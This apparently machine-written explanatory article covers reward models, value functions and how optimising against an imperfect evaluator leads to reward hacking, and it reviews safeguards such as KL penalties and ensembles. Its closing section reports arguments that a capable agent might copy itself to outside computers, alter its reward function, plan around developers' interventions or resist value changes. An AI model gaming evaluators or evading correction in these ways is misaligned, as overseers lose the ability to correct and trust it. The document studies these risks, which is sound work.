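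The bootstrapped method allows for people who are wrong about how the world works. Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure and wrongly believes that the robot can pass through the left wall and reappear on the right. The person will prefer behaviour that heads for the left wall. An agent that knows the wall is solid and uses a method based on advantages would infer that the person wants the robot to be at the wall. The bootstrapped method can instead attribute the preference to a high V at the wall and leave r unchanged.

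Marklund and Van Roy tested this on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people who shared a goal but disagreed about whether the robot could pass through walls. Both sets of choices led to the same reward function. Rewards ranged from 0 to 1, and reducing the typical error to 0.1 took roughly 15,000 comparisons of three-step paths. Larger differences in V slowed learning considerably. Comparing only paths that ended in the same square avoided this, because V then cancelled out.

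They also worked out which methods recover the person's goals when the assumption about choices is wrong, given unlimited data of a suitable kind:

| What people's choices depend on | Fitting rewards alone | Fitting advantages | Fitting bootstrapped returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards so far | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantages, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantages, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
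| Bootstrapped returns | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped method succeeds wherever either of the others does, but ordinary preference data for language models would not be enough for it to separate r from V. When a rater compares two finished answers to a prompt, each score is r for that answer plus V for the resulting text. Because r and V always appear together, the data determine only their sum. Separating them would require comparisons in which the same state appears at different points, or evidence about what the rater expects to happen next.

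### Making a reward model predict its own final score

A standard reward model gets no training signal before the last token, so its earlier scores are close to meaningless. Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), trains every earlier score to predict the final one. Let r_k be the score after token k and r_K the score after the last token. The method adds two penalties for each answer to the Bradley-Terry loss:

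- 0.01 × Σ (r_k − r_K)², which resembles Monte Carlo fitting
- 0.1 × Σ (r_k − r_{k+1})², which resembles temporal-difference learning

Training holds the later score fixed in both penalties. In the second penalty, letting both scores move would distort them, as it distorted the values of B and C in the earlier example. The evidence for fixing the later score in the first penalty is less clear. Nikulkov says that leaving it free damages final accuracy faster, but the published figures show the opposite. With that penalty alone and a weight of 0.1, accuracy was 88.3% with the later score fixed and 90.8% with it free.

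The main test measured how often the preferred answer had the higher score, first at the end and then halfway through. Results are in percent:

| Base model | Standard, end | Standard, halfway | TCRM, end | TCRM, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 | 48.0 | 84.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 | 52.3 | 86.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 | 52.0 | 90.4 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 | 60.1 | 93.6 | 88.9 |
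| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 51.1 | 92.5 | 84.7 |

Accuracy at the end hardly changed, while accuracy halfway through rose by 5 to 34 percentage points. When trained on maths problems with labels only for final answers, TCRM could also find the first wrong step in a solution. Its average F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and correct solutions, was 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best earlier method using such labels. A process reward model of similar size trained on step labels scored 73.5. TCRM trained on general preferences scored only 23.7, so its ability to find errors depends heavily on the training data.

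Nikulkov then used the same model as both reward model and critic in PPO. Without training the critic further, this cut peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, and a separate reward model rated the resulting policies about as highly as those from ordinary PPO. A version that trained a small add-on to the critic saved as much memory but no time. Its answers won 33.7% of the time against 34.3% for ordinary PPO in a comparison judged by another language model.

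These results are encouraging for TCRM as a critic, which predicts the reward model's final score. They are weaker evidence that its predictions are accurate, because the experiments set λ to 1, so errors in the critic's predictions added noise to the policy's training without biasing it.

Nikulkov also tested whether the early scores are average final scores. They started too low for preferred answers and too high for rejected ones. This alone is not a fault, since even a perfect forecaster would on average underrate the eventual winners at the start. In a second, more telling test, high early scores tended to rise further and low ones to fall further. The early scores were therefore not extreme enough and did not fully reflect the text already available.

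Even perfect forecasts of the final score could be wrong about the true reward R. The error at token k has two parts:

r_k − E[R] = (r_k − E[r_K]) + E[r_K − R]

All the averages are over possible continuations of the text so far. The two penalties reduce the first part but not the second. If the reward model scores confident answers 0.5 too high, a coherent version will learn to add that 0.5 as soon as the confident tone appears. Its scores will be smoother and more consistent, but the 0.5 error will remain.

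The penalties also don't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes neither the preference loss nor either penalty, since all three depend only on differences. Consistency with the final score can help someone locate the words that changed that score, but they would need new human judgements or evidence of what happened later to find out whether the change was justified.

### Pretraining a value model instead

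If the critic only has to predict a fixed reward model's scores, the reward model may be unnecessary. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, train a value model directly on preference data, freeze it, and use it to train the policy. In one version, preferred answers end with a reward of 1 and rejected answers with a reward of −1, and temporal-difference learning passes these rewards back to earlier tokens. The model also takes sample answers from the policy being evaluated as input, because the value of a partial answer depends on which policy completes it.

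*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) takes a related approach in robotics, deliberately fitting value functions to human corrections. When a person takes over from a robot, the method treats the corrected behaviour as better than what it replaced. It also compares the robot's actions just before the person stepped in, which show when the person thought things were going wrong.

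Huang and colleagues argue that learning a critic from a fixed reward model adds no information, because no new human feedback arrives while the policy trains. New answers contain no new information about human preferences, but they do show how often the current policy recovers from a bad start. Huang and colleagues also prove that a learned critic and a frozen value model give nearly the same policy updates if both are close to the current policy's true values. This follows almost directly from the assumption, because two estimates close to the same function must be close to each other. The assumption is hard to satisfy as the policy changes, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen model may fail if the policy changes a great deal.

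The labels of 1 and −1 give the scores a fixed scale, which Bradley-Terry training does not. But each label depends on the other answer in the pair. A mediocre answer gets 1 if it beat a terrible one, and a good answer gets −1 if it lost to an excellent one. The Bradley-Terry loss accounts for the quality of the other answer, but regression onto these labels doesn't.

The value model scored the better of two held-out answers higher 68.1% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a critic trained during PPO. Both used the same 8-billion-parameter base model. This test favours the value model, because a PPO critic learns to predict its own policy's results, not to rank answers from other models. Compared with a reward model trained on the same data, the value model did worse on easy chat comparisons (88.3% against 95.5%) and better on hard ones (67.5% against 58.5%).

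Policies trained with the frozen value model did at least as well as those trained with PPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts where another language model judges the answers, an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions scored 39.2 with the frozen value model and 36.3 with PPO. For a base model of the same size, the scores differed by only 0.1. Training that base model with the frozen value model used 23% less memory than PPO and took 32% less time per step.

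None of these tests compared the predicted values with the average results of many continuations, so we don't know how well calibrated the model is. The method does avoid the mistake in the three-state example, because it uses each value to judge the token just written and never sums the values as rewards.

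## What happens when an AI system is optimised against the evaluator?

A search or training algorithm that maximises an evaluator's score moves towards the cases the evaluator overrates. An error that raises every score equally does not affect which action is chosen, but a few large overestimates can make the chosen actions much worse. Such overestimates can exist even when the average Bellman residual or average value error is small. New outcomes can correct an overestimate after the system acts on it, provided the action has not already done lasting harm.

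### Errors that change a decision

Suppose a language model can continue a solution with method A, which succeeds 70% of the time, or method B, which succeeds 68% of the time. It takes whichever method the evaluator scores higher:

| Evaluator | Score for A | Score for B | Choice | Success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.70 | 0.68 | A | 0 |
| Overrates both by 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.88 | A | 0 |
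| Overrates B by 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.71 | B | 0.02 |

The evaluator that overrates both methods has more than 13 times the average error of the one that overrates only B, but it still leads to the right choice. Its offset would matter only if we needed more than the right ranking.

To see which errors matter in general, write each score as the true value plus the value error Δ. The chosen option scores at least as high as the best one, so

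V(best) − V(chosen) ≤ Δ(chosen) − Δ(best)

If the evaluator's errors on the chosen option and the best option are equal and in the same direction, they cancel. The loss can be largest when the evaluator overrates the chosen option and underrates the best one. If no error is larger than e in either direction, one choice loses at most 2e.

### How much a greedy policy can lose

A greedy policy takes the highest-scoring action at every step, so it can lose up to 2e many times over. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that if estimates of the optimal Q-values are never off by more than e, then

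loss ≤ 2e/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the limit is 2, or 200 times the error. If the evaluator scores states, and the policy looks one step ahead using known rewards and transition probabilities, the limit is 2γe/(1 − γ), or 1.98. Errors of up to α in the rewards add 2α/(1 − γ), so a learned reward that is off by up to 0.01 would roughly double the limit.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls the bound pessimistic but finite. A policy loses that much only if the errors favour a worse action by the maximum amount at every step. Without discounting, the loss over T steps is at most 2eT, by the same argument. Guaranteeing that greedy choices over 500 tokens reduce the success probability by at most 0.01 would require every Q-value to be accurate to within 0.00001.

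Singh and Yee also warn that a policy can fail completely while losing little discounted reward. If an agent could earn a reward of 1 by reaching a goal 50 steps away, and γ is 0.9, a policy that never reaches the goal would lose only 0.005 in discounted reward, measured from the start.

The Bellman residual also limits the loss. Let C be the largest absolute residual, computed with the best next action in the target. The value error is then at most C/(1 − γ), and substituting this for e gives a limit of 2C/(1 − γ)². For C = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 200. Jiang and Xie give a formula that leads to a much tighter limit:

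loss ≤ (average residual where the greedy policy goes − average residual where the optimal policy goes) / (1 − γ)

Both averages are taken over signed residuals, weighted by the policies' discounted occupancies. Neither average can exceed C in size, so the loss is at most 2C/(1 − γ), which is 2 in this example instead of 200. A value error of 0.01 gives the same limit, although a residual of 0.01 allows a value error of up to 1. If that error is a constant overestimate, the two averages cancel and the greedy policy loses nothing.

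A small residual can therefore be a better guide to good decisions than to accurate values, but it must be small in every state that the greedy or the optimal policy visits. In the formula, the harmful errors are positive residuals on the greedy policy's path and negative residuals on the optimal policy's path. The data must cover both paths, but nobody knows the greedy policy's path before training. According to *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, no general bound of this kind exists for the projected residual, which TD learning reduces to zero.

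*Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) proves a better result for problems with continuous states and actions. Under certain stability conditions, and for estimates close enough to the optimal values, the loss is at most proportional to the square of the residual, so halving the residual divides the limit by four. As a one-step example of how a loss can shrink this fast, suppose that steering at angle a has a true value of −a², and the evaluator adds an error of 0.1a. The best angle is 0, but the estimate is highest at a = 0.05, where the loss is only 0.0025. A choice between two tokens has no flat peak like this, because a small error either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it.

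### Rare overestimates and average error

Suppose a reward model scores a language model's answers to a maths problem. Half of the answers are wrong and score 0, 49% are right and score 1, and the remaining 1% are wrong but score 2 because they contain a trick. If right answers should score 1 and wrong ones 0, the reward model's average absolute error is only 0.02.

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It returns a right answer if none of the n answers contains the trick and at least one is right, which has probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ:

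| Answers generated | Right answer returned | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.98 |
| 8 | 92% | 1.07 |
| 64 | 53% | 1.47 |
| 256 | 8% | 1.92 |

The average score keeps rising, but beyond about eight answers the search increasingly finds the trick instead of a right answer.

A low average error guarantees a small loss if the data contain every available answer often enough. Suppose each answer makes up at least a share q of the data, and the average absolute error is a. The errors of the chosen answer and the best answer both count towards that average, so their sum is at most a/q. The loss is no larger than that sum. If q is one in 10,000, this bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.01 only if the average error is 0.000001 or less.

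However small the average error is, the loss can still be large if the overrated answer is rare enough. If the trick appeared in one answer in a million, the average error would be 0.000002, but an optimiser that always used the trick would get every problem wrong.

Fitting to true outcomes has the same limit, because overestimating one answer in a million adds almost nothing to the average squared error. Minimising the Bellman residual adds another problem, because it may not determine unique values outside the data.

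Better data cannot always help. Jiang and Xie describe a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different place. With two choices at each of 20 steps, it has about a million paths. At least one path must make up no more than a millionth of any dataset, so the coverage coefficient for the policy that follows that path is at least a million. Text has the same structure, so an evaluator can only score most answers by their similarity to answers in its data, and an optimiser can exploit any misleading similarity.

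### Extrapolation error and pessimism

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from recorded data without trying it out, faces this problem. It can misjudge the value of actions missing from the data, which researchers call extrapolation error. Maximisation bias and bootstrapping make these errors worse. An agent that could interact with its environment would discover that an action is overrated by trying it, but an offline algorithm can't make that correction.

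Jiang and Xie explain the usual remedy, pessimism, with a one-step problem. Suppose a hospital has recorded 1,000 outcomes of its standard treatment, which works for 60% of patients, and four outcomes for each of 100 experimental treatments, which each work for 40%. There is a 93% chance that at least one experimental treatment succeeded all four times. If one did, choosing the treatment with the highest observed success rate would select one that seems to work every time but actually works for 40% of patients.

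A pessimistic method ranks the treatments by the lower end of a confidence interval. If the intervals are wide enough that all 101 contain the true values with 95% probability, the lower end is about 0.54 for the standard treatment and about 0.02 for the lucky experimental one. When the intervals do contain the true values, the loss is at most the amount by which the method underrates the best treatment, however uncertain the estimates for the other treatments are.

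For problems with many steps, Jiang and Xie describe a pessimistic method based on the Bellman residual. For each policy, it considers every value function whose estimated mean squared residual on the data is below a threshold. It takes the lowest starting value among these functions, then chooses the policy whose lowest value is highest. The resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Methods that simply maximise the estimated value need data that cover every candidate policy.

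The guarantee requires that the available functions include the true values of every policy under consideration. For the comparison policy, they must also include the Bellman target of each available function. The threshold must be high enough to keep the true values in the set, but a higher threshold makes the method more cautious.

Pessimism can also reject a better policy because the data for that policy are incomplete. In the three-state chain, if the last transition is missing from the data, every constant prediction has zero residual. If values must lie between 0 and 1, the pessimistic value is 0, although the true value is 0.6. The method would instead choose a policy with complete data and a true value of 0.4.

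The computation is also difficult, because it requires a search for each policy's lowest plausible value. An algorithm called PSPI alternates this search with small changes to the policy, then picks one of the resulting policies at random for each run. The search is guaranteed to be efficient when predictions are weighted sums of known features, but not when they come from neural networks.

### Measurements on reward models

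In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how optimising a language model against a learned reward model affects the quality of its answers. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As they optimised the language model against a proxy, its gold score rose and then fell. The score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which measures how much the probabilities of the answers have changed. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no clear formula for its effect.

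In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to make up to 300,000 comparisons between answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these comparisons, then used each proxy to choose among answers to 128 new prompts. They tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score each proxy reached.

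This peak rose roughly in proportion to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy trained without label noise, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, log M explained 99.0%, and √M explained 80.3%. When the labels were noisy, log M fit slightly better than √log M. The results show strongly diminishing returns to data but do not establish the exact formula.

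Aouad and colleagues derive the square-root form from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution. The average gain in quality over the starting policy is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence that the optimiser may use, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, the data limit the gain to 2.3σ with 600 comparisons and 4.2σ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit.

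The same analysis suggests a KL budget of about log(pM). Choosing the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For p = 0.01, the budget corresponds to choosing the best of about 15 answers for M = 600 comparisons, and about 8,000 for M = 300,000.

In this model, a proxy prevents the decline if it scores each answer by its expected true quality given all the comparisons. The average score of the selected answers then equals their expected true quality, however strongly the optimiser selects. In the best-of-n example, such a proxy would give 0 to an answer with the trick if it were clear from the data that the trick never works. Ordinary calibration is much weaker, because it averages over all answers with the same score.

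The judge in these experiments was a learned model, so the experiments could not detect errors that the judge shared with its proxies. The researchers also kept the policy's weights fixed and selected or reweighted its existing answers. Training could make the policy often behave in ways that sampling would almost never find.

True quality does not always decline when a system is optimised against an imperfect evaluator. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an analysis that identifies four possible patterns as selection gets stronger. True quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then improve. The pattern depends on which answers the evaluator misjudges and how common those answers are.

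Optimisation can exploit an evaluator's error without changing any weights. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the share of the system's explanations that a judge model approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge was more likely to approve, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

### How the safeguards work

A penalty on KL divergence discourages a policy from concentrating on answers that the starting policy rarely gives. If a set of answers has probability q under the starting policy, a policy that always chooses from that set has a divergence of at least log(1/q). In the best-of-n example, this minimum is 0.7 for right answers and 4.6 for the trick. A policy limited to a divergence of 1 could therefore answer correctly every time, but could not use the trick every time.

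On a harder problem, 1% of the answers might be right and 5% might contain the trick. Learning the trick would then require a divergence of 3.0, compared with 4.6 for learning to answer correctly, so the penalty would favour the trick. As Wahi points out, distance from the starting policy does not by itself determine how vulnerable a system is. A strict penalty also prevents the policy from learning good answers that it rarely gave before.

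An ensemble scores each answer with several evaluators and gives more weight to low scores. This helps when the evaluators disagree about unfamiliar answers. If three evaluators score a trick answer at 2, 0.5 and 0, taking the lowest score removes its advantage. If all three had learned the same mistake, even the lowest score would be too high. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* uses a softer version of the lowest-score rule, multiplying each evaluator's weight by exp(−score/β), so a smaller β brings the result closer to the lowest score. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation but do not eliminate it.

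Recalibration during training uses recent outcomes to update the chance of success assigned to each score. Suppose that half of the answers with a score of 2 are excellent and half contain the trick, so each has a 50% chance of success. If training makes the trick nine times as common as excellent answers at that score, the chance falls to 10%. Recalibration can track this change, but it cannot separate excellent answers from tricks with the same score. A correction that preserves the order of the scores also leaves every best-of-n choice unchanged.

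Retraining the evaluator on fresh outcomes from the current policy can also correct the order, because optimisation makes overestimated answers more common in the new data. In the best-of-n example, about 1 in 100 random answers contains the trick, compared with about 47 in 100 answers that each won a best-of-64 selection.

*Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* gives a bound on a policy's loss that supports using the policy's own outcomes to evaluate it. An evaluator that gives the current policy's exact values cannot overestimate what that policy does, so the bound's term for residuals along the policy's own path disappears.

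Underestimates are harder to correct this way. A policy avoids actions that the evaluator underrates, so it collects no outcomes that would reveal the mistake. Some exploration can find these actions, but it also tries bad ones.

Fresh outcomes must also come from a source other than the evaluator. Maths answers are easy to check, but human judgements cost money and contain errors. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but the benefit shrinks with each round.

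### Whether feedback arrives in time

AI researchers disagree about whether continued feedback would keep a highly capable agent under control. An agent that plans ahead may use a learned value function to judge a plan before acting on it. Training brings this function close to the real rewards in familiar situations. The two can still differ when the agent invents a new kind of plan, and the reward for that plan arrives only after the agent has acted.

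For most plans, the agent can learn from a bad result and do better next time. Some alignment researchers argue that learning afterwards would be too late if the agent had copied itself to an outside computer or changed its own reward function, because it could then prevent people from correcting it. These researchers also expect a sufficiently capable agent to anticipate that its developers might intervene, and to plan around them.

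The opposing view is that continued learning makes unfamiliar situations familiar to the agent. Each bad result provides new training data, and developers can change the reward when they notice a problem. David Silver and Richard Sutton rely on this kind of feedback in their 2025 preprint on agents that learn mainly from experience. They propose that users' feedback should help determine which measurable results the agent pursues.

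Critics of that proposal reply that adjusting the reward helps only if at least one of the available rewards is safe to maximise. If every available reward favours harmful behaviour when an agent pursues it hard enough, more accurate values would only make the agent better at that behaviour. Neither fitting to outcomes nor reducing the residual would fix this failure, which is different from value error.

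An agent might also avoid experiences that would change its values. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted, even though the drug would feel rewarding. An agent could refuse to tamper with its own reward signal for a similar reason. This would be useful if its current values were good, but it would also protect bad values from correction.

The disagreement depends largely on whether people can notice and reverse an agent's worst mistakes. They could in the reward-model experiments, where a bad answer did no harm and could not prevent later correction, so those experiments provide little evidence about plans that would disable oversight. Rare mistakes are also hard to find by testing. If an evaluator badly overrates a harmful action in one decision in a million, a test of 100,000 decisions has a 90% chance of missing the error, but an agent that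 makes a billion decisions would encounter it about 1,000 times.
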